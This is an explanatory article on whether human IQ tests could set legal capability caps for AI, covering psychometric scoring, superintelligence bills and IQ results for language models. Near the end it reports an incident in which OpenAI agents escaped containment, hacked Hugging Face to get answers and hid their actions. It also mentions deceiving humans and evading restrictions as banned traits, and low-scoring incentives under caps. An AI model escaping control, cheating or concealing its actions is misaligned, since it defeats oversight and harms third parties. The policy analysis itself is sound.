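# Can human psychometric scales define legal capability limits for AI systems?

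## What a human-normed score is, and what a legal limit needs

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities and traits, mostly with standardised tests. Alfred Binet and Theodore Simon published the first practical intelligence test in France in 1905, to find schoolchildren who needed special teaching, and psychologists have since built tests for army recruits, job applicants and patients. Some lawmakers, campaigners and AI companies now want a limit on how far artificial intelligence (AI) may match or exceed human ability. A capability cap is a legal rule that forbids anyone to build or release an AI system whose measured ability is above a stated level. Such a rule needs a scale, and tests made for people are the obvious candidates because a human level is already marked on them.

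### From a raw score to an IQ

A raw score is a count, such as 34 right answers out of 50. It means little on its own, since the questions may have been easy or hard. Glutting tells future teachers in *Glutting's Guide for Norm-Referenced Test Score Interpretation, Using a Sample Psychological Report* that a raw score needs a referent. The referent can be a fixed standard, as in a driving test, where other candidates' results don't matter. It can also be the scores of other people, as in a human-normed test, and the sample of people used for that comparison is called the norm group.

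The Wechsler scales are the most widely used IQ tests. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) describes how the publisher normed the fifth edition of the adult scale, the WAIS-5. Between February 2023 and January 2024, examiners tested 2,020 people aged 16 to 90, with 180 in each age band up to 69 and 100 in each band above that. The sample closely matched the US census on age, sex, ethnicity, education and region.

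A percentile is the share of the norm group that scored lower than the test-taker. An IQ expresses the same standing in different units. Suppose that people in one age band average 50 raw points, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread around the average) of 8. Someone with 62 points is z = (62 − 50) / 8 = 1.5 standard deviations above average. The conversion is

IQ = 100 + 15z

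which gives 122.5. If scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, that is about the 93rd percentile.

| IQ | z | Share of people at or above | Expected number in a norm group of 2,020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 in 2 | 1,010 |
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 | 320 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 46 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 | about 3 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 0.06 |

IQ points therefore measure rarity among people. The step from 130 to 145 takes a test-taker from one person in 44 to one in 741, but the arithmetic doesn't show that this is as large a gain in reasoning as the step from 100 to 115. The table also shows how few people there are to test at the top of the scale. The National Research Council's *Mental Retardation* (2002), a study of disability benefits whose title is the clinical term of its day, explains that publishers often extend their norms beyond the people they tested by continuing a straight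 line, with no assurance that the result is accurate. Its minimum standard for a test's ceiling, the highest level the test can distinguish, is that the test should separate the top 3 percent of people from the rest, which corresponds to an IQ of about 128. A cap aimed at systems better than nearly everyone would fall where publishers have the least data.

Norms also go out of date. Americans' scores rose by about 3 points a decade through most of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, so old norms inflate new test-takers' scores. The rate varies, and Winter and colleagues found a rise of only 1.2 points a decade among 186 people who took both the fourth and fifth editions of the Wechsler adult scale. A statute that names one edition fixes the performance it allows, even though people may go on improving, while a statute that names "the current edition" lets the permitted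 performance change whenever the publisher tests a new norm group.

### Age equivalents

IQ was originally calculated as mental age divided by actual age, times 100. A six-year-old who performed like an average nine-year-old had an IQ of 150. Psychologists gave up this formula, but they still use a form of mental age called the age equivalent, which is the age at which the average person gets a given score. To produce age equivalents, a publisher tests children of every age, works out the average raw score at each age, and matches each score to the age with that average. If seven-year-olds average 24 points and eight-year-olds average 27, anyone who scores 27 gets an age equivalent of eight years, whether the test-taker is five or forty.

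Age equivalents are easy to understand but also easy to misuse. The average scores of neighbouring ages often differ by only a few points, and Brookes Publishing's *TILLS Frequently Asked Question* mentions clinical tests on which one or two extra raw points move the age equivalent by half a year or more. About half of all typical eight-year-olds score below the eight-year-old average, and so get an age equivalent below their real age. Pearson's *Interpretation problems of age and grade equivalents* adds that the units are unequal, which makes it improper to sum, subtract or average them. The method also requires average scores to keep rising with age, because if they peak and then fall, one average score can belong to two different ages. The National Research Council notes that the ability to solve unfamiliar problems peaks in adolescence and then declines, while learned knowledge keeps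 growing into old age.

Age also causes trouble for ordinary IQs, because the examiner looks up the raw score in a table for the test-taker's age. On one older children's scale, the same raw performance could give an IQ 11 points lower a day later, if the child had moved into the next age table. An AI system has no age in this sense, so whoever scores it has to choose a table, and that choice changes the IQ.

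### Measurement error

Nobody gets the same score every time. Reliability expresses how consistent a test's scores are, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the standard error of measurement (SEM) converts it into points. It is the typical distance between an observed score and the average that the same taker would reach over many testings, which psychologists call the true score. Cummins and Hussey (2025), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, give the standard formula:

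SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

For an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.95, the standard error of measurement (SEM) is 15 × √0.05, or about 3.4 points. A 95 percent band extends 1.96 SEMs, about 6.6 points, on either side of the score.

If a legal cut-off is set at 130, an observed score of 130 is compatible with true scores from about 123 to 137. A test-taker with a true score of 127 will reach 130 nearly one time in five, and one with a true score of 133 will fall short just as often. More reliable tests narrow this range but don't eliminate it. The WAIS-5 has a reliability of 0.97 when estimated from the consistency of its parts, and 0.93 when estimated from 201 people who took it twice, about a month apart. The first figure gives a range of 5 points either side and the second a range of 8, so a law worded "allowing for measurement error" leaves the size of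 the allowance undefined.

The formula also assumes that scores are equally precise for everyone, which Cummins and Hussey point out is seldom true. Error grows towards the extremes, according to the *Brief of Amici Curiae the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities* (2025), filed in a US death-penalty case. The Supreme Court had already recognised in 2014 that IQ scores are imprecise. One reason the brief gives for the larger error is that norm groups contain few people with very low scores. They also contain few people with very high scores, so error grows at that end too.

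For an AI system, the human figure is at best a placeholder. A person's score varies with mood and fatigue, while a model's score varies because it picks its words partly at random, a reworded question can bring a different answer, and the company that runs it may update it without notice. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends that researchers measure each of these separately by repeating the whole test 5 to 100 times, using equivalent rewordings, and testing different settings and versions. More runs reduce only the random part of the error, not the error from a question whose wording happens to suit the model.

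### Whether the score measures the ability

A perfectly repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For example, the first edition of the Peabody Picture Vocabulary Test, published in 1959, reported the total score as an IQ. But the test covers one part of intelligence, understanding words, and its scores agreed only modestly with those of full-length IQ tests. The 1981 revision stopped calling the score an IQ.

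The gap can be wider with machines. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave a standard sexism questionnaire to 17 large language models, then had them write reference letters for men and women. Models that scored as more sexist on the questionnaire tended, if anything, to write less sexist letters. The questionnaire measures attitudes, and ability tests may well fare better. Still, the National Research Council puts the burden of proof on anyone who uses a test for a purpose its manual does not support, and no IQ manual supports testing software.

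Comparing two groups on one scale takes a further condition, measurement invariance: the test has to relate to the underlying ability in the same way in both. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write the relation for a single test item *i* as

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the underlying trait, which nobody observes directly, and Xᵢ is the score on item i. The intercept αᵢ is the expected score when ξ is zero, the loading λᵢ is the points gained per unit of ξ, and εᵢ is noise. Strict invariance means that test takers with the same ξ have the same spread of scores regardless of group. In practice, psychologists check first for equal loadings and then for equal intercepts.

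An invented example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Let ξ be in standard deviations, with zero as the human average, and suppose a vocabulary item has an intercept of 10 and a loading of 3 in people. A person one standard deviation above average should then score 13. Suppose the intercept is 16 and the loading 0.5 in language models, which have read far more text than any person. A model one standard deviation below the human average should then score 15.5. An examiner who interprets that score using the human intercept and loading will infer an ability 1.8 standard deviations above average, or an IQ of about 127, when the model's ability on that scale corresponds to an IQ of 85.

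*Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* reports that even among people, tests are often not invariant between generations. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) recounts that invariance has also failed where researchers gave personality questionnaires to language models. Sühr and colleagues compare giving models these questionnaires to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, which may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Lin treats direct comparisons of human and model scores as uninterpretable until someone has shown that both the loadings and the intercepts match.

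A regulator that cares only about what a system can do could forbid any system that solves more than 40 of 50 listed problems. This rule doesn't require invariance, because it doesn't depend on any claim about an underlying ability. But it loses the appeal of a human test, because the limit is no longer defined in terms of human-level intelligence.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Suppose people average 18 on a 30-item puzzle test, with a standard deviation of 4. A model that can solve 18 items without having seen the answers should get an IQ of 100. If its training data included the answers to 8 of the other items, it would score 26, which is an IQ of 130. The nearest human parallel is the practice effect, where someone's score is inflated because they took the same or a similar test again too soon. A partial check is to reword the items,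 as Jung and colleagues did, and see whether the score drops.

### What a legal limit has to specify

If a statute said only "No one may release an AI system with an IQ above 130," its drafters would have to settle six questions before anyone could obey or enforce it.

- The scale: which test and edition, which norm group and age table, and whether the limit applies to the total or to each part. The main WAIS-5 score combines seven subtests. A system with an uneven profile, far above people on vocabulary and far below them on visual puzzles, could stay under the limit on the average.
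- The number, together with a rule for the error band. With a band of 6.6 points, officials who want to be confident that a system is over the line will act only at 137. Officials who want to be confident that it is under the line will act from 124.
- The test conditions: time allowed, pictures or text, access to tools such as a calculator or web search, fresh or published items, and the number of attempts. With an SEM of 3.4, a system whose true score is 133 has about a 64 percent chance of getting below 130 at least once in five independent attempts. If the developer may choose which attempt to report, the cap has moved.
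- The tester: the developer, a regulator or an outside examiner, and who keeps the unpublished questions.
- The moment of testing: during development, before release, or after every update.
- The consequence: a refused release, a recall, a fine, or some lighter duty.

A rule based on a test score can be a cap, a trigger or a licence, depending on the consequence it attaches to the score. A cap forbids scores above a limit. A trigger imposes duties when a score exceeds the limit, such as an outside audit or a report to a regulator, and the developer may carry on once it has met them. A licence requires a minimum score, so a candidate who fails a medical exam may not practise. The law usually tests people for licensing, and licensing practices do not transfer easily to a cap.

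A licensing exam has to be accurate only around the minimum standard, where there are plenty of candidates to calibrate it on. A cap at or above the level of the best people needs accuracy where candidates are scarce. Licensing examiners also worry mostly about candidates cheating to raise their scores, whereas a developer under a cap gains from a low score. Clinicians already look for signs of poor effort in the people they test, as AAIDD notes, but norms for judging a person's effort give no obvious way to judge a program's.

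A trigger has these weaknesses too, but its mistakes do less harm. A harmless system that scores 131 by luck undergoes an unnecessary audit under a trigger, whereas under a cap it could not be released at all. A legislature can therefore set a trigger at the bottom of the error band and accept many false alarms. With a cap, it has to choose between risking a ban on harmless systems and risking the release of dangerous ones, and a wider error band puts more systems in the range where either mistake is possible.

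## Bills and draft treaties that forbid AI from matching or exceeding human cognition

By September 2026, lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom had proposed bans on superintelligent AI, as Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that "superintelligence" generally refers to AI that would go beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that could equal human reasoning. The bills don't distinguish between the two terms.

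None of these proposals is known to set its limit with a human-normed test. The American sponsors' summary of their bill, the earlier Senate bill that resembles it, and the British draft contain no IQ figure, exam score or age. Press accounts of the American bill as introduced don't mention any either. Where the drafters compare AI with people, they use ordinary words and leave others to turn those words into a measurement.

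### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of the banned system, and meeting either is enough. The first covers a system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in "a broad range" of tasks or fields. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

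The bill as introduced seems narrower than the summary. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes it as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and Roll Call also writes of AI that "exceeds" human cognition. These are journalists' paraphrases, so the bill may still contain the word "match". If they are accurate, both changes favour developers. The bill would allow a system that only equals people, which the summary would ban, and "most" requires more than half of the tasks, while a third might satisfy "a broad range". Sanders gave another version at the announcement, where, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he spoke of AI smarter than any human. That would put the line above the most able person alive.

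These versions can give very different results. Suppose officials list 200 cognitive tasks, and a system matches or beats the average adult on 150 of them, the average specialist on 90, and the best living person on 12.

| Compared with | Share of tasks | "A broad range" | "Most" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average adult | 75% | Banned | Banned |
| Average specialist | 45% | Probably banned | Allowed |
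| Best living person | 6% | Allowed | Allowed |

The system is the same in every row, but whether its developer is a criminal depends on the choice of comparison group. Neither the summary nor any account of the bill mentions this choice.

The summary also covers a system that "can easily be modified" to reach the human level. Otherwise, a developer could release a weakened model and let customers restore its abilities. Because of this provision, testing the product as sold is not enough. Examiners would also have to decide whether easy modifications include a better-worded request, a connection to web search, or a week of further training.

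Alongside the ban on superintelligence, the bill bans systems with at least one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for use inside the company. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first characteristic as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call lists three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. None of these five characteristics is defined by comparison with people.

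A separate pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations, a type of legal limit called a compute threshold. Stan reports that the pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Individuals who broke the bans or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty."

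### The earlier Senate bill

The phrase "match or exceed" was already in use in Congress a year before the Sanders–Casar bill, when Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). According to the paraphrase in Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill treats superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people across most domains, and modify itself.

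Sanders and Casar seem to have separated the parts of this definition. The 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal version requires a system to have all three properties at once. In the 2026 bill, meeting the comparison with people is sufficient by itself, and so is the ability to modify its own functions, now one of six precursor traits. The 2026 bill would therefore ban a narrow system, such as a chess program, that rewrites its own code, or a very able system that works only when someone gives it a task, though neither would meet the 2025 definition.

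Much less also depended on the definition in 2025. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a testing programme in the Department of Energy, and developers of advanced AI would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. Anyone who deployed a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. No test result would by itself make a system illegal. The programme would help Congress judge whether superintelligence was likely to arise, and within 360 days of enactment the energy secretary would have to recommend standards and licensing rules based on the test results. A vague definition does little damage when officials use it to decide what to study, but in a criminal statute it would leave companies unsure what they may build.

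The text of another Senate bill, S. 2604, on the website Bill Sponsor, defines AGI as systems with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The bill calls for a report on AGI, while the Sanders–Casar summary uses similar wording to describe superintelligence, which that proposal would ban.

### Definitions that do without a human level

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the harm a system can do, rather than by how it compares with a person. ControlAI is a campaign group that wants superintelligence banned, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented its bill in the British Parliament. In the group's draft, a system is superintelligent if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom by neutralising, subverting or getting around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or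 the police. A system of middling ability might therefore be illegal if enough copies of it, working together, could paralyse the police. A system that could only write mathematical proofs would be legal, even if it outdid every mathematician.

Nobody can safely test whether a system would defeat the army, so most of the draft deals with earlier signs. It requires the Home Secretary to list four "precursor skills": cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. A developer who deliberately works towards a "material improvement" in one of these skills commits an offence, even if the work was meant to be beneficial. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. A company can be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

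An improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI would regard it as a meaningful increase in the system's skill. The rule therefore compares the system with what it could do before, so it needs no norm group and avoids the problem of whether a score means the same thing in a machine as in a person. However, the rule ignores how skilled the system already is. Becoming somewhat better at hacking counts as a material improvement whether the system was weak or already the best in the world. The draft softens this by requiring precautions to be proportionate to the risk, but the offence of deliberate improvement has no minimum skill level.

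Under clause 13(3), the Home Secretary may prescribe evaluation methods, thresholds or indicators, and a court must then treat them "as evidence (but not conclusive evidence)" of a material improvement. Suppose the regulations name a set of simulated break-ins and a threshold of 60 percent. A developer whose model scores 62 could argue that the model had seen the exercises in training, and an expert could still testify that a model scoring 58 had materially improved. This is a sensible way to treat a measurement with a margin of error, but it doesn't give companies the certainty that makes a numerical limit attractive to them.

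A human-normed test could enter British law through the next subsection, which requires the Home Secretary to make developers identify and manage capabilities that aren't dangerous themselves but are likely to carry over into the dangerous skills, because of shared techniques or "underlying competencies". General reasoning is the obvious candidate, and an official might well use an IQ-style test as an indicator of it, though the test would still be one piece of evidence among others.

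The draft also specifies who keeps the test questions, which the American texts leave to officials. Inspectors may test a system without the developer watching, and may forbid the developer to keep or copy the test content. This protects the questions from ending up in training data. Other parts of the draft need correcting. For example, the clause that sets fines for ignoring the prescribed precautions refers to subsection 13(7), which covers the Home Secretary's own duty to review them, but the offence is in 13(9).

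Two draft treaties also avoid human tests. The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, defines superintelligence by the ability to destroy humanity, which is close to the disempowerment definition in the Sanders–Casar bill. This definition states the danger exactly, but only the disaster itself could conclusively show that a system met it, so inspectors would have to argue from indirect evidence. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, drafted a treaty that bans human-level AI and enforces the ban by limiting computation. Preventing human-level AI is the reason for the limit, but inspectors would check compliance by counting operations.

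The most recent American text, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft that would, among other powers, let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow (*Transformer*, "The strongest AI bills yet", December 2026). Like the British draft, it compares a system with its predecessors, but it depends even more on the units of the scale. If regulators allowed a gain of 10 points a year, each point would have to represent the same gain in ability at every level. IQ points don't, because they measure how rare a score is.

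### What the regulator would have to decide

| Text | Which people | Which tasks | What share of them | Tested how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar summary | Not stated | Not listed | "A broad range" | Left to the new department |
| Sanders–Casar bill, as reported | Not stated | Not listed | Most | Left to the new department |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Not stated | Not listed | Most | Energy Department programme, with no pass mark |
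| ControlAI draft | None needed | Four skills, and the Home Secretary may add more | Any one skill | Prescribed thresholds and expert opinion |
| MIRI treaty | None needed | Destroying humanity | Does not apply | Indirect evidence only |
| Miotti treaty | None needed for the compute limit | None needed for the compute limit | Does not apply | Counting operations |
| SAFE AI Act draft, growth limits | None needed | Left to the government | Left to the government | Left to the government |

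The bills and draft treaties that rely on a comparison with humans have the largest gaps. "Human" could mean the average adult, a working professional, a team of professionals or a record-holder, with or without access to a computer or an AI system. If people may use AI during the test, the human standard rises each time AI improves, and a system that improves its users' performance might stay legal indefinitely.

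The choice of tasks matters just as much, because the share a system matches people on depends on how finely someone divides the list. Suppose a system matches people on 12 of 20 tasks, or 60 percent, and one of the eight it fails is reading diagrams. If officials replace that entry with six kinds of diagram, the same system matches people on 12 of 25 tasks, or 48 percent, which is no longer "most." A developer would lobby for a long list of whatever its models do badly, and campaigners would lobby for the opposite.

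IQ publishers face the same difficulty and settle it by choosing a fixed set of subtests and defending the choice in a manual. Sanders and Casar would leave the choice to the new department, advised by a board of AI experts. Congress normally delegates technical details, but here they largely determine whether a system exceeds the limit. In the 200-task example, changing the comparison group from the average adult to the best living person lowers the system's result from 75 percent to 6 percent.

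### Whether systems on sale in late 2026 would be illegal

Two writers who examined the Sanders–Casar bill within about five weeks of each other reached opposite conclusions about which AI systems it would cover. Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, argues that nothing on the market meets the definition of superintelligence, because no model shows general superhuman performance and the best ones still fail at tasks a competent intern can do. According to *Reason*, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies are already developing.

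Ganglani and Reason disagree partly because they are discussing different clauses. Ganglani is discussing the one on superintelligence, and Reason the one on precursor traits. In their September press release, the sponsors wrote that current models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of banned traits, and either is enough for the ban to apply. A court would want better evidence than a press release, and Reason cites some from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Lawyers could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the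 clause also covers a capacity to "automate" research, without that qualifier.

Reason therefore has the stronger argument about the precursor traits. The trait of deceiving humans also supports its argument, since a chatbot that writes a convincing false story on request has some capacity to deceive. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, so the sponsors presumably intend a narrower reading, and the new department could adopt one. Until it did, companies would have only the text of the statute to guide them.

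Ganglani's argument is weaker even on its own terms, because a system with an uneven profile can fail at some things an intern can do and still match people across a broad range of others. By late 2026 leading models matched or beat the average adult in translation, programming, mathematics and written questions on law and medicine. If the summary's wording is read with the average adult as the standard, it is hard to see how these models would be legal. If the standard is beating specialists at most cognitive tasks, their legality depends on which tasks are on the list. They would be legal under Sanders's phrase about being smarter than any human, if that phrase is read as covering every kind of task.

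The companies' own publicity may also matter. Axios reported that on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's new Astra model could qualify as AGI. If he meant AGI in the sense used in S. 2604, a system that qualifies would come very close to meeting the definition in the Sanders–Casar summary. A prosecutor would quote the remark, though OpenAI could reply that it uses the term in another sense.

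### The case for a human standard

Supporters of a human standard can point out that voters understand it. Almost anyone can form an opinion on whether companies should build machines that outthink people, but very few can say what capabilities 10²⁵ computing operations will produce. A democratic decision about how far AI should go has to be put in terms the public can use.

A human standard also limits what a system can do, however it was trained. Suppose better training methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a limit of 10²⁵ operations permits a system as capable as one that needed 8 × 10²⁵ when the law was passed. A limit set at human performance doesn't loosen in this way. Hawley and Blumenthal saw this problem, and their bill requires the energy secretary to propose oversight that accounts for improvements in "algorithmic efficiency".

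The argument from clarity works well for choosing a goal but much less well for defining a criminal offence. Sanders's spoken version, the summary and the reported bill sound alike, but the first would place the line above the best human, the second at the human level, and the third somewhere between the two. People who agree with the slogan may therefore be agreeing to different laws. Ganglani doubts that a company's general counsel could tell its engineers what they may train, and he calls prison for building something that nobody can yet define "a statement of fear". The vagueness is worse because, as Reason notes, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and an engineer can be reckless about crossing a line only if there is some way to tell roughly where it is. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give fair warning.

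In a reply quoted by Resistbot's petition for the bill, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries take an expert to interpret, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. He is right about the laws, since courts regularly decide whether a surgeon met the accepted standard of care. But they can do so because surgeons have a shared practice to testify about, and there is no comparable agreement on how to compare a machine with people across all cognitive work. The sponsors' system of advance approval would help. Roll Call reports that companies would submit their plans before development and get permission before public release, so once the department had been created, a company could ask it where the line was.

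Yampolskiy's point about timing is the stronger one, but it doesn't favour a human standard in particular. If waiting for proof is too dangerous, the law should stop developers well before the human level. The Sanders–Casar bill tries to do that with its precursor traits and compute threshold. Both would work the same way without the comparison with people.

Human-level ability may also be the wrong thing to fear. The bill aims to prevent machines that humans cannot control, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. In support, the announcement cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. According to Axios, the agents hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment and tried to hide what they were doing. A test that compares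 one system with one person would miss both the number of agents and their coordination. Defenders of the human standard can answer that a more capable system is still harder to control, other things being equal, and that a law may use more than one measure.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Casar later said, in an interview released on 11 November, that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Such a bill would need a definition of recursive self-improvement rather than a comparison with human cognition. According to Reason, the current bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

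## IQ tests given to language models

None of the bills or draft treaties seems to contain an IQ figure, but an IQ limit would be the simplest cap to write. It could, for example, ban the release of any system with an IQ above 130. Researchers and hobbyists have given IQ tests to AI systems for more than a decade, so there are plenty of scores to test such a rule on.

Uneven scores across the parts of an IQ test have made AI systems' overall results hard to interpret since early attempts. In *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015) gave the verbal part of a Wechsler test for young children to ConceptNet 4, a program that answers questions from a store of common-sense facts. It did best on vocabulary and similarities, and worst on word reasoning and comprehension, the part most associated with common sense. Because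 the scores differed so much, the researchers refused to conclude that the program had the verbal abilities of a four-year-old.

### The Wechsler adult scale

Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, gave ten language models subtests from the fourth edition of the Wechsler adult scale. They turned each question into a written prompt, with a picture where the subtest needed one. Two clinical psychologists scored the answers, using the norms for people aged 25 to 29. The subtests combine into indexes, which have the same scale as an IQ. Four of the models show the pattern, with percentiles in brackets:

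| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano | 89 (23rd) | 95 (37th) | Text-only model |
| Gemini Flash | 114 (82nd) | 139 (99.5th) | 50 (below 0.1) |
| GPT-4o | 141 (99.7th) | 150 (above 99.9) | 58 (0.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 (99.9th) | 145 (99.9th) | 81 (10th) |

Eight of the ten models reached at least the 98th percentile on verbal comprehension, and nine reached at least the 99.5th on working memory. Of the six that could take the picture tests, five scored below the 1st percentile.

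These models have since been superseded, but their scores show how much the effect of a cap would depend on its wording. The study produced no overall IQ because that score requires tests of processing speed, in which a person scans or copies symbols against the clock, and Galatzer-Levy and colleagues saw no clear way to give these to a model and keep the human norms valid. A statute that limited the full Wechsler IQ would therefore have banned none of the ten models. A plain average of the three indexes, which is cruder than the Wechsler method, would have put GPT-4o at 116 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 124, so both would have been legal under a limit of 130. If the limit had applied to each index separately, both would have been banned.

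The choice of which part of an IQ test to use rarely matters as much for people as it does for language models, because people who do well on one part tend to do well on the others. The six models had gaps of 64 to 89 points between their verbal and perceptual scores. Only about 0.2 percent of the norm group had a gap that large.

### TrackingAI's public and offline tests

Most of the IQ figures for AI that appear in the news come from Maxim Lott's website, TrackingAI. In his post *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024), Lott describes starting with the online test from Mensa Norway, a branch of the high-IQ society. It has 35 matrix puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one missing. GPT-4 could not earn a score when shown the pictures, sometimes because it misread a shape and then reasoned correctly from the mistake. Lott then described every puzzle in words, precisely enough for a clever blind person to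 draw it. GPT-4 took this version twice and averaged 13 right answers, for an IQ of 85, the lowest the test reports. Each question is worth about 3 IQ points in that range, so Lott used the same rate to estimate scores below 85 for weaker models. Random guessing gets about 6 answers right, for an IQ of 63.5.

The Mensa questions are on the public web, so any developer's training data may include them. After OpenAI's o1 got 25 of them right, Lott made a second set of questions and kept it offline. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that o1 kept its lead over the other models on the new questions. By 2025 TrackingAI was publishing results for both sets. According to TAO Daily, TrackingAI's score for the next model, o3, was an average over seven runs.

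The latest offline scores in news reports date from July 2026, before the release of GPT-6. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) gives 136 for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and 130 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. No model had got past 130 offline in the previous year, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026), although scores on the public test were already above 140. The highest reported public score is 150, for GPT-5.4 Pro, in CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test*. For three earlier models there are scores on both tests, the first two from CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* and the third from AIgazine:

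| Model | Public test | Offline test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |
| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| Grok-4 | 136 | 126 | 10 |

A limit of 130 would have banned o3 on the public test and allowed it on the offline test with 14 points to spare.

Contamination is the obvious explanation for o3's 20-point gap, but difficulty could also contribute, since CryptoSlate describes the offline questions as harder. Testing a sample of people who had seen neither set of questions would help separate the two. If they averaged 100 on the public test and 92 on the offline one, difficulty would account for 8 of the 20 points, leaving 12 that contamination might explain. The offline test also needs such a sample because a score of 136 on it means what a Wechsler 136 means only if a representative group of people has answered the same questions.

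Grok-4 and o3 tied on the public test, but Grok-4 scored 10 points higher on the offline one. Harder questions should have lowered both scores by about the same amount, so something else explains the gap. Perhaps o3 had memorised more of the public answers. But if offline questions are also worth about 3 points each, the gap is only three or four questions, and a few puzzles may have suited Grok-4 better.

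A small gap wouldn't prove that the offline score was uncontaminated, either. To test a commercial model, Lott has to send the questions to the company that runs it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on a competition in machine reasoning, acknowledges that this creates some risk of leakage for its own unpublished questions. A model may also have been trained on thousands of puzzles of the same type without seeing any of Lott's, and keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent that.

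### How adapting a test moves the score

A human test has to be changed before a model can take it. Turning pictures into words took GPT-4 from no score to 85, and the effect was larger for some later models. On TrackingAI in June 2025, o3 scored 133 with the puzzles in words and 86 with the pictures. Text-only models took the top ten places in Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025), a chart of TrackingAI data from that month. Whoever writes the description solves part of the puzzle by deciding which features of a shape to mention. By July 2026 the difference had disappeared at the top of the ranking, where ETtoday reports that the versions of GPT-5.6 that look at the pictures match the text-only score of 136.

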